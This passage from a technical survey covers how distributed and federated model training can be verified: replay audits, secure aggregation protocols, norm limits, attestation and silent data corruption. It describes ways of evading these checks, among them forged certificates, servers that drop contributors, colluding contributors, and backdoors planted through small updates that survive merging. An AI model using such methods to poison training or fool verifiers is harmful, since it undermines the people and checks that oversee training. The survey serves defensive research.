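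Liu and Sharma do not claim that this protection is fully secure. They gave the software to an AI model, Kimi K3, and asked it to forge a certificate, which it had not managed to do after eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit. Their formal proofs assume a stronger alternative, a virtual machine that produces a cryptographic proof of its own execution. That alternative would remove the need to trust hidden code, but the overhead they measured is for the white-box version.

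The verifier must also stop the trainer from starting again whenever a replay catches it, so the verifier registers one attempt in advance and treats an abandoned run as a failure. Liu and Sharma estimate that a trainer that could restart freely would need about 100 full runs to get a false certificate. The sampling formula gives a much lower number for small attacks. If 100 steps are wrong, 37% of runs escape detection, so the trainer would need fewer than three attempts on average. With one wrong step, it would usually succeed on the first attempt.

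### Steps that average gradients across machines

When several machines average their gradients, a replay has to repeat the work of all of them. OPEN-1B shows how one device can do this. The run used 48 processors in six groups of eight. Each processor added up gradients from several small batches. The software then averaged the eight results in each group in a fixed order and combined the six group averages in a fixed pattern of pairs.

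An auditor computes each processor's gradient in turn and adds it to a running sum, in the same order as the cluster, so it never has to store all 48 gradients at once. It then applies the optimiser and compares hashes. A match confirms that the averaging was correct and that each gradient came from the stated data.

Fixing the order slows communication. With two groups, the exchange between them took 1.13 times as long as with Nvidia's standard software, and with six it took 3.54 times as long. The slowdown was greater with six partly because the pairing works best when the number of groups is a power of two. Hashing the state added about six seconds to each step, but Donaghy and colleagues expect to reduce that time by moving the hashing to the graphics processors.

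At the speed they measured on eight H100 processors, a single H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and about 2.4 years to replay the whole run. They therefore propose that many people each audit a few steps. If 200 auditors independently replayed a random 2% of the run, the chance that all of them would miss a single wrong step would be less than 2%. Auditing one step can take much longer than 15 minutes because the release contains full checkpoints only every 100 steps. To audit a step between checkpoints, an auditor must first replay the steps since the last checkpoint, unless someone else supplies the state.

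This kind of audit requires access to every contributor's data. That is possible for OPEN-1B, whose dataset is public, but not for hospitals that train a model together because they cannot share patient records. A hospital could replay its own training step privately, but the others would have to trust the result.

Each trainer in Verde's experiments used a single graphics processor, and Arun and colleagues left communication between processors to future work, so the paper establishes nothing about averaging across machines. With a fixed order like OPEN-1B's, the averaging could become another operator in the graph. If two trainers agreed on every gradient but not on the average, the referee would repeat the averaging. If they disagreed on one machine's gradient, the referee would trace the dispute back through that machine's computation.

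For a model of OPEN-1B's size, 48 gradients in 32-bit format take about 309 gigabytes, too much for a small referee. But the trainers could divide the average into blocks, as with a merged checkpoint, and narrow the dispute to one block. If a block has a million entries, the corresponding entries from all 48 gradients take 192 megabytes.

Liu and Sharma tested their system on two processors that averaged their gradients. Replaying a step recomputes the new weights from the old weights and the batch, so it includes the averaging. The other 99% of steps are not replayed, and for those the certificate commits the trainer to a claimed result but does not prove that it was the correct average. None of the reported attacks targeted the averaging, and one party controlled both processors. If different parties owned the processors, they would all have to trust the signing program on the machines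 that ran the replay.

In principle, a verifier could use the projections to check the average at every step. In plain gradient descent, the weights change by the average gradient times minus the step size. Because projections are linear, the projected weights must change by the same multiple of the average of the contributors' projected gradients, apart from rounding. The system cannot make this comparison now because it records only hashes of the projections. The projection directions would also have to stay secret until the combiner had committed to its result, as in any random-projection check.

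## Tests of protocols with missing, invalid or colluding contributors

A mathematically sound check can leave some of a contributor's questions unanswered. Even if a hospital has verified that a published total is the sum of the updates from a list of contributors, the server may have shown other hospitals a different list. One of those hospitals may also have given the server the secret that the check relies on, or sent an update that damages the model.

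### Agreeing on who took part

In the earlier example, contributors A, B and C sent 4, 7 and 1. If the server leaves out C, publishes a total of 11 and lists only A and B, a fingerprint check passes, because 4 and 7 add up to 11. C can object if it sees that it is missing from the list. But the server could show C a different list, with all three names and a total of 12. Each contributor would then see a correct sum for the list it received, and C would not know that A and B had continued with a different model.

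The contributors therefore have to agree on one list and one total, which they do in VeriFL by signing a common summary. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) points out that contributors can also compare hashes of the model they received at the start of a round, in case the server sent them different models.

An agreed list does not show why a name is missing. C may have lost its connection, or the server may have ignored its message. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) addresses part of this problem with a public record, in which the server names the contributors it has excluded for sending invalid updates. An excluded contributor can use the record to prove that its update passed the checks, and the other honest contributors then stop the round.

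Leaving out contributors also threatens privacy, since a total without B and C is just A's update. In *ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues, 2023), which uses two servers, the honest server withholds any total that covers fewer than a set number of contributors.

### When the key and the list fall out of step

A mismatched list can also make contributors reject a correct total. In 2023, Eltaras and colleagues published EVP, a protocol for hospitals, banks and similar organisations. Each contributor n has a private key Kₙ, and all contributors share a secret number α. For an update xₙ, the contributor sends the tag Kₙ + αxₙ. The server adds up the tags, and the contributors compare the sum with K + αX, where X is the published total and K is the sum of the private keys.

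*On the Completeness of Verifiable Secure Aggregation in the Presence of Dropouts* (Zarinjouei, 2023) points out that EVP fixes K too early. Auxiliary organisations compute K from everyone who joins at the start of the round, but the server can only add the updates that arrive later. Suppose A, B and C have keys 10, 20 and 30, α is 3, and all arithmetic is modulo 101. The tags are then 22, 41 and 33.

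| | All three send updates | C drops out, original protocol | C drops out, repaired protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published total X | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| Sum of the tags | 96 | 63 | 63 |
| Key K | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| K + 3X | 96 | 93 | 63 |

In the middle column, the server has done everything correctly, but the two values differ by 30, which is C's key. The check fails after any dropout unless the missing keys add up to zero, which is extremely unlikely. Contributors would have to discard good rounds or learn to ignore failed checks.

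In Zarinjouei's repair, the auxiliary organisations wait for the server to announce whose updates arrived, then compute K from those contributors only. This takes a few extra encrypted messages. Because the announcement comes from the server, the check still passes if the server leaves a contributor out of both the list and the total, as in Rajabi and Toorani's system.

### A temporary marker in the model

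*Repurposing Backdoors for Good* proposes that contributors use a backdoor as a temporary marker to look for their own updates in the aggregate, without relying on a list.

1. Before training, each contributor privately chooses a patch of 2 × 2 pixels, a position for it and a target label. A secret schedule assigns one contributor to each round as its verifier.
2. The verifier computes its normal update. It then computes a second one that teaches the model to give the target label to images with the patch, multiplies it by ten so that it survives the averaging, and adds it to the first.
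3. After the server has published the new model, the verifier tests it on the patched images. It accepts the round if the model gives the target label for at least 70% of them.

The server receives only masked updates, which do not reveal which contributor is the verifier. Later training overwrites the marker. When training ends, each institution also fine-tunes its own copy of the model on clean data.

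In tests on three image datasets, the response stayed above 70% when the server included the verifier's update and fell to about 10% when it did not. If the server leaves out a fraction ρ of the contributors in each of k rounds, the paper gives the chance of detection as

1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ.

With a tenth of the contributors missing, the chance of detection is 10% over one round, 65% over ten and more than 99.99% over a hundred. The formula assumes that each round is an independent draw, but the schedule gives every contributor exactly one turn per cycle. A server that always omits the same contributor is therefore caught by the end of the first cycle if the test works. If it omits one of 100 contributors in a single round, the chance of detection is 1%.

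According to the paper, the markers have a negligible effect on accuracy. The plotted accuracy after fine-tuning is close to that of ordinary federated averaging, but the paper does not quantify the difference.

A marker gives only statistical evidence because it depends on how a network responds. A fingerprint check has a proven limit on the chance that a wrong total passes, whereas the marker test's 70% threshold comes from experiments and would need new experiments for a different model or a larger group. Small error rates also add up over many rounds. If the test wrongly failed 1% of honest rounds, 100 honest rounds would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. A strong response also shows only that the verifier's update reached the model, not that the server added everything correctly, and the other contributors have to trust the verifier's report of the result.

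The marker's main attraction is its speed. For ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million weights, it took 1.03 seconds per round, compared with 1,934 seconds for LightVeriFL. But LightVeriFL is slow because it uses a homomorphic hash. At the rates Zhou measured, making and checking a random-projection fingerprint for a model of that size would take about ten seconds, and it would detect any error in the total as long as the random vector stayed secret.

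### Contributors who help the server

The number α in EVP, like the random vector in Zhou's scheme, is a secret that every contributor holds. If even one contributor shares the secret with the server, a passing check no longer means the total is correct.

VerifyNet, which preceded VeriFL, relied on the server not obtaining the shared key of its homomorphic hash. The preprint *Enhanced Security Verifiable Secure Aggregation Scheme in Federated Learning* questions that assumption and reports that VerifyNet tolerates little collusion with the server. It proposes generating the key with a randomised method so that the server cannot obtain it, and adds protection against the reuse of data from earlier rounds. With 500 contributors and updates of 5,000 entries, the two changes added 0.58% to the computation and 3.46% to the communication on a local network.

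A homomorphic hash with public generators, like the one in VeriFL, needs no shared key, which removes this risk. Proofs and repairs still need outside scrutiny. In *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption*, Cheon and Jang (2025) forged results that passed the checks of three recent schemes for verifying computations on encrypted data.

### Limiting the size of a hidden update

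A server that receives only masked updates cannot detect whether one is a thousand times larger than the rest, but it can require each contributor to prove that its update is below a certain size. The usual measure of size is the L2 norm, or length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Another is the L∞ norm, which is the largest absolute value of any entry. The update (3, −1, 4) has an L2 norm of √26, or about 5.1, and an L∞ norm of 4.

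*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) sets the limit at 1.5 times the median of the update lengths that contributors report. If five contributors report 3, 3.5, 4, 5.1 and 60, the median is 4 and the limit is 6. Reporting 6,000 instead of 60 would not change the limit. The longest update could move the average of the five by 12 without the limit, but no contributor can move it by more than 1.2 with the limit in place. Updates usually shrink as training progresses, so the limit shrinks too.

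The contributor must then prove that the squared length of its update is at most 36. Bell and colleagues use Lagrange's theorem that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. The squared length of (3, −1, 4) is 26, which is 10 less than 36, and 10 equals 3² + 1² + 0² + 0². The contributor commits to 3, 1, 0 and 0 along with its update, and proves that the seven squares add up to 36. If the squared length were above 36, the remainder would be negative, and no four squares could add up to it.

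This is not enough in modular arithmetic. The update (3, 4, 4) has a squared length of 41, which is too large. But with the extra numbers 8, 4, 4 and 0, the squares add up to 137, which is 36 modulo 101. The contributor also needs a range proof that all seven numbers are small. If none is larger than 4, their squares add up to at most 112 and cannot reach 137. *ACORN* uses a modulus above 2²⁵⁰, so a very rough range proof is enough. The contributor must also prove that its masked update contains the committed values. Otherwise, it could prove that one update is within the limit and send another.

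RoFL needs a separate commitment for each entry in an update, while ACORN needs one 32-byte commitment for the whole update. Bell and colleagues compared how much data each contributor would send if there were 1,000 contributors and each update had about 262,000 entries. An unprotected update takes 705 kilobytes, the version of ACORN that detects invalid updates takes 1,032 kilobytes, and RoFL takes more than 51 megabytes.

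EIFFeL has the contributors check one another. Each splits its update into shares and sends one to every other contributor. If at most m contributors are malicious, any m + 1 shares are enough to rebuild the update, while m shares reveal nothing. The others use their shares to check a proof that the update is valid. The validity test can be anything an arithmetic circuit can express, not just a limit on the update's length. Correcting each false answer from a malicious contributor takes two extra shares, so the system needs 3m + 1 shares and works only if fewer than a third of the contributors are malicious. Bell and colleagues put the data exchanged at 94 megabytes per contributor for 100 contributors and updates of 10,000 entries, compared with 47 kilobytes for ACORN.

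In ELSA, each contributor splits its update between two servers, which together compute the update's length without seeing the update itself. The contributor also supplies random numbers that speed up this computation and a short hash of the messages the servers should exchange. An honest server can therefore detect if the other deviates in a way that threatens privacy.

| System | Who checks the updates | After an invalid update | Reported cost |
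|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL, Lycklama and colleagues | One server | The server rejects it, but malicious contributors can still block the total | 278 s per round for 48 contributors and 62,000 weights |
| ELSA, Rathee and colleagues | Two servers that must not collude | The servers leave it out | 1.9 s for the same size |
| ACORN, detecting version, Bell and colleagues | One server | The round stops | A contributor's round, including training, rises from 0.9 to 18.8 s for 62,000 weights |
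| EIFFeL, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues | The other contributors and one server | The contributors leave it out | 2.4 s per round for 100 contributors and a small digit classifier |

Rathee and colleagues could not run RoFL's code, so they took its times from the RoFL paper, and the comparison with ELSA is therefore approximate. ELSA also needs a second server that everyone trusts not to collude with the first. The detecting version of ACORN stops the round when it finds an invalid update, so a single malicious contributor can halt training. A second version removes invalid updates instead, but Bell and colleagues did not time it, and its security proof assumes that the server follows the protocol.

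Other multi-server designs reduce the contributors' work further. *Differential Secrecy for Distributed Data* (Talwar, 2022) has the servers estimate an update's length from a random projection, which requires nothing extra from the contributor but lets through updates somewhat above the limit. *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2024) checks the limit exactly and reports that contributors send a few percent more data, compared with 16 to 32 times as much in earlier systems.

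All these measurements are for small models. On a laptop, ACORN took 285 seconds to generate a proof for about a million 16-bit entries. If the time grows in proportion to the number of entries, a proof for 8 billion weights would take about 25 days.

Norm checks protect the server from the contributors but do little for a contributor who distrusts the server. Lycklama and colleagues guarantee a correct result only if the server follows the protocol. Rathee and colleagues state that if the server is malicious, ELSA keeps the updates private, but both the total and the norm check may be wrong. A contributor who wants to verify the sum still needs a fingerprint check or an equivalent.

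### Why small updates can do harm

A limit on length says nothing about an update's direction. As Talwar notes, a malicious contributor can always submit any vector within the limit.

Lycklama and colleagues tested limits on update size by trying to plant wrong answers in two image classifiers. Without a limit, one contributor could plant them in a single round by sending a greatly enlarged update. With a suitable limit, this attack failed. A malicious contributor who took part in every round also failed when the target was a common type of image. In that case, the model gave the planted answer less than 10% of the time.

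For rare images, however, the planted answer reached 50% under the same limit, after 75 rounds for handwritten digits and 500 for colour photographs. The honest contributors had few or no such images, so their updates did little to correct the error.

For example, suppose one of 30 contributors pushes a single weight by 0.6 in every round, which moves the average by 0.02. If honest training undoes half of the accumulated error each round, the error never exceeds 0.04. If the honest contributors' data does not involve this weight, the error is never corrected and reaches 1.5 after 75 rounds, even though every update was within the limit and the server added them all correctly.

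Lycklama and colleagues nevertheless consider norm limits worthwhile. When a server picks a few phones at random from hundreds of thousands, an attacker is unlikely to be chosen in every round unless it controls more than 1% of the phones. This does not apply to a few hospitals, or to the eight workers in the DiLoCo experiments, where every contributor takes part in every round. Limits also become less effective as the number of attackers grows. For common digits, the attack almost always failed when up to 6.6% of the contributors in a round were malicious, but with 26.7% the model gave the planted answer more than half the time.

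The inclusion marker described earlier conflicts with these limits because the verifier deliberately enlarges part of its update. A limit loose enough to admit the marker would also let an attacker submit larger updates.

### Defects that survive a correct merge

The marker experiments also show that correct averaging can carry one contributor's planted behaviour into the shared model, because the method depends on that behaviour surviving averaging. Later training rounds can overwrite such a behaviour, but a one-off merge has no later rounds.

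Whether a defect survives depends on the merging rule and the other parents. Suppose a hidden unit computes ReLU(wt − 0.8), where t is 1 if a trigger is present and 0 otherwise. A defective parent has w = 2, so the trigger produces an output of 1.2. Clean parents have w = 0, so their output is always 0. The table shows correct merges of one defective parent with clean ones, starting from a base where w = 0.

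| Merge | Merged w | Output when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|
| Average with one clean parent | 1 | 0.2 |
| Average with three clean parents | 0.5 | 0 |
| TIES with three clean parents, if trimming keeps the change | 2 | 1.2 |
| Median with three clean parents | 0 | 0 |

TIES keeps the defect at full strength because it averages only the changes that remain after trimming, and here only one parent changed this weight. The median removes the defect, but for the same reason it would remove a useful skill that only one parent had learned. The weights would be identical if w = 2 helped the model recognise a rare disease instead of causing a defect.

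A combiner could prove that it computed any of these four merges correctly, but the proof would not reveal the trigger. To find the defect, someone has to examine the parent models or test the merged model. Ordinary tests, including ones that score each contribution by its effect on the loss, can miss the defect if no test input contains the trigger.

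## Evidence from working training systems

Gauntlet, a system for training language models with unvetted contributors, relies mainly on scoring each contribution by its effect on the loss. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) explains that anyone with suitable hardware can upload pseudo-gradients and earn tokens on the Bittensor blockchain. A validator scores the pseudo-gradients and selects which ones to average.

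### How Gauntlet scores an update

The validator takes the current weights θ, a contributor's pseudo-gradient Δ and a random sample D of the training data. The score is

L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D),

where L is the loss and β is a small step size. A positive score means that the update lowers the loss. The scores fluctuate from round to round, even for a contributor who always works in the same way, and the validator has time to test only a few contributors per round. It therefore ranks the contributors it has tested and feeds the rankings into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games.

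Contributors can read one another's uploads, so one could copy another's update. To discourage this, Gauntlet assigns each contributor its own data in every round, and the validator computes the score on both the assigned data and random data. An update usually helps most on the data that produced it. If it lowers the loss by 0.05 on the assigned data and by 0.03 on random data, the validator records +1. A copied update wasn't produced from the copier's assigned data, so the validator records −1 about as often as +1. The validator multiplies the rating by a running average of these results, which stays near zero for copiers.

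The validator runs quicker checks on more contributors. It checks that an upload arrived on time and in the right format, and compares two values from each tensor of the contributor's model with the corresponding values in its own copy. Each failure multiplies the running average by 0.75, so ten failures in a row reduce it to about 6% of its former value.

A high score does not show that a contributor computed its update correctly. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its loss is (w − 3)². If w starts at 0, the loss is 9. A correct gradient step of size 0.1 moves w to 0.6 and lowers the loss to 5.76. A contributor who skips the calculation and guesses that w should be 1 lowers the loss to 4 and gets a better score. Lidin and colleagues accept this by design because they want contributors to try different settings or use more data. Verification by replaying a prescribed program would treat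 those changes as errors.

### Two open training runs

The first run trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model for 20,000 rounds. Each round averaged the updates of the 15 top-scoring contributors, but the validators could run the loss test on only five contributors per round. At least ten of the 15 updates therefore entered the average without a loss test that round, based on their senders' earlier results and the quicker checks.

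Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a contributor could build up a good rating and then send one enormous update. To limit the damage, the software scales all updates to the same length before averaging them and uses only the sign of each entry in the average.

The finished model and a model trained conventionally with 15 workers both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings for short texts. Lidin and colleagues could only estimate that the contributors processed 100 to 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the conventional model. They do not give the total number of contributors.

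*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, much larger run that trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone could participate, but each contributor was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. At least 70 contributors took part in total. On average, 24.4 contributors submitted updates each round, and 16.9 of those updates, or 69%, were included in the aggregate. The validator measured the loss for only a subset of contributors, and the report does not give the subset's size. If the validator still tested five per round, it would have tested about a fifth of the active contributors.

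Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. On HellaSwag it scored 80.6%, compared with 84.3% for LLaMA-2-70B. The comparison is not controlled, because LLaMA-2-70B is older and was trained on different data and nearly twice as many tokens. Still, the results show that a large run with unvetted contributors can produce a useful model. Earlier runs over the internet, such as INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, admitted only approved participants.

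Neither Gauntlet run provides a detection rate, because nobody knows how many contributors were malicious. The validator may have rejected an update because its contributor was dishonest, or because the update was faulty or less useful than the others.

### Who checks the validator and the aggregate

In both runs, the averaging is easy to check because contributors can read each other's updates. They upload their updates to cloud storage, then download the selected ones and compute the new model themselves. In Covenant-72B, each compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, so repeating one average of 17 updates means downloading about 33 gigabytes. Checking every average after the run would require roughly 180 terabytes of stored updates, assuming about 5,500 rounds.

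Checking which updates were selected is harder. Bittensor has several validators, who deposit tokens that they can lose for dishonest or faulty work, and it combines their scores to decide on payments. But in the version that Lidin and colleagues describe, the validator with the largest deposit provides both the list of updates to average and the checkpoints that new contributors start from. If it leaves out a good update, everyone else will average the wrong set, even if they do the arithmetic correctly. To detect this, another party would have to repeat the loss tests on the same data samples and reconstruct the ratings.

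Comparing model weights does not help, because the comparison treats the validator's copy as correct. A contributor who corrected a mistake in the validator's model would drift from that copy and eventually lose rating. Lidin and colleagues say later versions could spread these tasks over several validators.

### Averaging every piece twice

*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks the average directly. IOTA also runs on Bittensor, but each contributor holds only part of the model. Contributors who train the same layers periodically average their weights. The system splits these weights into as many pieces as there are pairs of contributors and gives each pair one piece. Each member of the pair averages that piece and uploads the result for comparison with the other member's.

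With three contributors, A and B average the first piece, A and C the second, and B and C the third. If A uploads false averages, its results differ from B's on the first piece and from C's on the second, while B and C agree on the third. One disagreement is not enough to identify who is wrong, but a contributor who disagrees with nearly everyone stands out. In an illustration with 50 contributors, this pattern exposed all ten deceptive ones.

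The method duplicates only the averaging, which takes far less computation than training. It also tolerates dropouts well, since a piece is lost only if both members of its pair fail. If five of 50 contributors fail, the group loses 10 of 1,225 pieces, or 0.8%.

Collusion is a greater problem. Ten colluding contributors form 45 pairs and could upload matching false averages for 45 pieces, or 3.7% of the weights. Two contributors with the same owner can compare their assignments to find the piece they share, although Quinque and colleagues argue that contributors cannot collude because each sees only its own assignments. A fingerprint check would still catch the false average if neither contributor knew the random vector it used.

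IOTA's validators also replay some of the contributors' training without telling the contributors when. Quinque and colleagues called their results preliminary and planned to validate them in the production release.

### Corrupted messages between layers

IOTA gives different layers to different machines, an approach called pipeline parallelism. The first machine passes its outputs, called activations, to the machine with the next layers. In the backward pass, the machines send gradients with respect to those activations in the opposite direction. These messages are not added together, so a fingerprint of a sum cannot be used to check them.

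An error in an early layer can also grow as it passes through the network, because networks apply nonlinear functions, such as squaring. Doubling an activation that is 10% too large leaves the error at 10%, but squaring it increases the error. Suppose a dishonest machine sends 1.1 instead of 1, and three honest machines each square what they receive. The correct value stays at 1, while the false one becomes 1.21, then 1.46 and then 2.14, so the error grows from 10% to 114%. A monitor that tolerates errors of up to 50% would accept the dishonest machine's message and flag the last honest machine instead.

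*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted verifier nodes between groups of layers to catch errors near their source. Several workers run each group on different data, and a verifier node keeps a running average of the messages they send. For activations, the new running average is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the workers' current average. If the old running average is 2 and the workers' current average is 2.1, the new running average is 2.01.

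The verifier node measures how far each message is from the running average and compares this distance with recent ones. Suppose the middle half of the recent distances lie between 0.1 and 0.3, a range 0.2 wide, and the median is 0.2. A standard statistical rule flags any distance that differs from the median by at least 1.5 times the range's width. Here that difference is 0.3, so the node flags distances of 0.5 or more. SENTINEL adjusts the factor of 1.5 to keep false alarms rare, and uses four measures of distance.

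The system normally removes a worker after five violations, but a long run of steps without a violation reduces the count. When a node flags a message, it also notifies the nodes after it, so that they do not flag honest workers for errors those workers inherited.

In the main tests, 128 workers, about a quarter of them malicious, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Without an attack, the final loss was about 3.82.

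| Corruption | Malicious workers caught | Flagged workers that were malicious | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations replaced by zeros | 100% | 100% | 3.809 | 11.761 |
| Activations replaced by random values | 100% | 100% | 3.827 | 7.778 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 88.9% | 3.841 | 7.675 |
| Noise added to activations | 91.7% | 84.6% | 3.830 | 3.892 |
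| Gradients replaced by random values | 100% | 100% | 3.818 | 9.595 |
| Gradients replaced by noise designed to look normal | 79.2% | 100% | 3.943 | 4.176 |
| All gradient signs reversed | 0% | None flagged | 3.893 | 3.893 |
| 1% of gradient signs reversed | 0% | None flagged | 3.990 | 3.982 |

SENTINEL caught the most destructive attacks but missed every worker that reversed gradient signs. This is probably because gradients from different batches average out to nearly zero, so reversing one barely changes its distance from the running average. For example, if the running average is 0.1, a gradient of 2 is 1.9 away from it, and the reversed gradient, −2, is 2.1 away.

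Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, undetected attacks can affect convergence by at most an amount proportional to the detection threshold. Attacks within this limit can still cause noticeable harm. Reversing 1% of the gradient signs raised the loss by 0.17, so the model gave each correct token about 16% less probability on average.

The results were also weaker for larger models. With 4 billion parameters and 176 workers, SENTINEL caught 69% of the malicious workers in a mixture of activation attacks, and 95% of those it flagged were malicious. The final loss was 3.714, compared with 3.668 without an attack. In a test with 1.2 billion parameters and 64 workers, it missed every worker that added noise to its activations. When workers sent old activations instead, it caught them all, but most of the workers it flagged were honest.

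The researchers planted the attackers in these controlled tests. The method needs trusted verifier nodes, honest workers for the first and last layers, an honest majority at every stage, and a warm-up period with only honest workers. It does not check how workers with the same layers average their gradients. Dolatabadi and colleagues leave that to robust rules such as Krum, which they successfully combined with SENTINEL. They rejected random replay because some attacks can ruin training within a few steps. Duplicating all the work would catch every attack in the table but halve the training speed.

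### Certifying the code that handles hidden updates

SENTINEL's verifier nodes need access to the messages they check. Contributors who want to hide their updates from the combiner can instead rely on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter what happens inside. Remote attestation lets a contributor check which program is running there.

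1. The processor computes a hash of the program as it loads.
2. It signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
3. The contributor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program whose source code is public.
4. If they match, the contributor encrypts its update so that only the attested program can read it.

Suppose contributors A, B and C send 4, 7 and 1 to an attested program that adds its inputs and signs the total, 12. They know which code produced the total, but someone still has to read that code to check for bugs. If a bug makes the program skip the last input, the processor will still attest to it. The operator also controls which messages reach the program, so contributors need some way to check the list of participants.

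*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage et al., 2024) describes Google's design for using attestation in federated learning. Each phone encrypts its data and attaches a policy that lists the permitted computations. An attested service called the ledger holds the keys and releases them only to programs that the policy allows. It also tracks how often programs use the data, so that an operator can't run the same analysis many times and average out the noise that protects individual users. The main goal is privacy, but the guarantee depends partly on correct aggregation, so the design must also let outsiders verify the aggregation code.

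Eichner and colleagues say the privacy guarantee holds if either the hardware works as its manufacturer promises or nobody has compromised the rest of the platform. They exclude physical attacks on the hardware, flaws in the processor, and side channels, which reveal secrets through clues such as timing. A data-centre operator who exploited one of these weaknesses might therefore defeat the protection. An attacker who extracted the attestation key could also certify a program that never ran.

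Federated learning runs at scale in products such as phone keyboards and voice assistants, but outsiders cannot necessarily verify the aggregation. According to Eichner and colleagues, Meta's system, Papaya, uses trusted hardware for secure aggregation but is not externally verifiable. Phones mask their updates with random noise and send the encrypted seeds for that noise. Eichner and colleagues work for a competitor, Google, but they also say that Google's earlier system offered outsiders no verification beyond open-source code. *Federated Learning in Practice* (October 2024) still described the attested architecture for training large models as a prototype.

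*ExclaveFL* (Guo and Paverd, 2024), a research system, uses attestation to cover the whole training process. Protected environments sign a record of each step, including the combiner's aggregation, and the records form a graph that an auditor can check. Verifying a sum requires that nobody can alter the program, but the program does not need to keep secrets. ExclaveFL therefore uses environments whose software holds no secrets, so data-leakage attacks have nothing to extract.

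### Silent data corruption

A defective processor can run the right program and still produce wrong results without warning, an error engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from Meta and Google. Meta attributed six interruptions to such errors during 54 days of training Llama 3, or one every nine days. Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) adds that the heavy load of training can trigger defects that factory tests would probably miss.

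Ma and colleagues studied 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each with a healthy machine and ran the same training program on both. Healthy machines gave identical results under this set-up, so any difference came from a fault. On the worst faulty machine, 2.9% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong on average, while three machines showed no errors in that test. The error in the gradient for a single step never exceeded 5.1% of the true gradient's length.

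During pre-training, the loss on the faulty machines was almost identical to that on the healthy ones, but the weights gradually drifted apart. One machine made no errors for the first 450 steps. Most models fine-tuned on faulty machines performed about as well as those from healthy machines. However, one model's loss rose suddenly near the end of fine-tuning, and that model scored zero on a reading test, compared with 90.8% for the model from the healthy machine.

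Loss tests like Gauntlet's would therefore probably miss many of these errors, which are also too small for norm checks to catch reliably. A fingerprint would reveal a fault in adding the updates, but not one that corrupted an update before its contributor fingerprinted it. Verde's referee could trace the error to a single operation, but would reject the honest trainer with the faulty chip as if that trainer had cheated.

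### Checksums and repeated steps

For linear operations, engineers can add checksums. Suppose a processor multiplies two matrices:

- A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4).
- B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- The product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

The columns of A add up to (4, 6). Multiplying this row by B gives (62, 72), which matches the column sums of C, as it should. If a fault changes the 50 in C to 58, the second column adds up to 80 instead of 72, and the check fails.

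This is Freivalds's check with a row of ones in place of the random vector. It is suited to detecting accidental errors, but a dishonest operator could evade it by making changes that cancel out. For the average of several updates, the equivalent checksum is the sum of each update's entries.

In floating point, the check needs a tolerance for rounding, which can hide small errors. When Ma and colleagues tried checksummed matrix multiplication on the faulty machines, it did not detect the errors reliably. These checksums also do not cover nonlinear operations.

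Ma and colleagues concluded that repeating the computation may be the best solution. They suggested adding a machine that repeats another machine's work at each step and compares the two gradients when the machines average their gradients. With 1,000 regular machines, the extra one would have only a 0.1% chance of catching an error that occurred in only one step. If it checked the machines in turn, it would take at most 1,000 steps to catch one that made errors at every step. The developers of Gemini used standby machines in a similar way to scan for corruption, and the Occamy-1.0 team recomputed part of its merge to guard against faults.

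In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) repeat a training step only when its update looks harmful. They studied faults in the training of models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters and found warning signs such as sudden jumps in the size of the gradient. Recomputing the most recent step after a warning effectively limited the damage. Because the method targets harmful updates, it may miss errors as small as most of those Ma and colleagues measured, though such errors can gradually change the weights.
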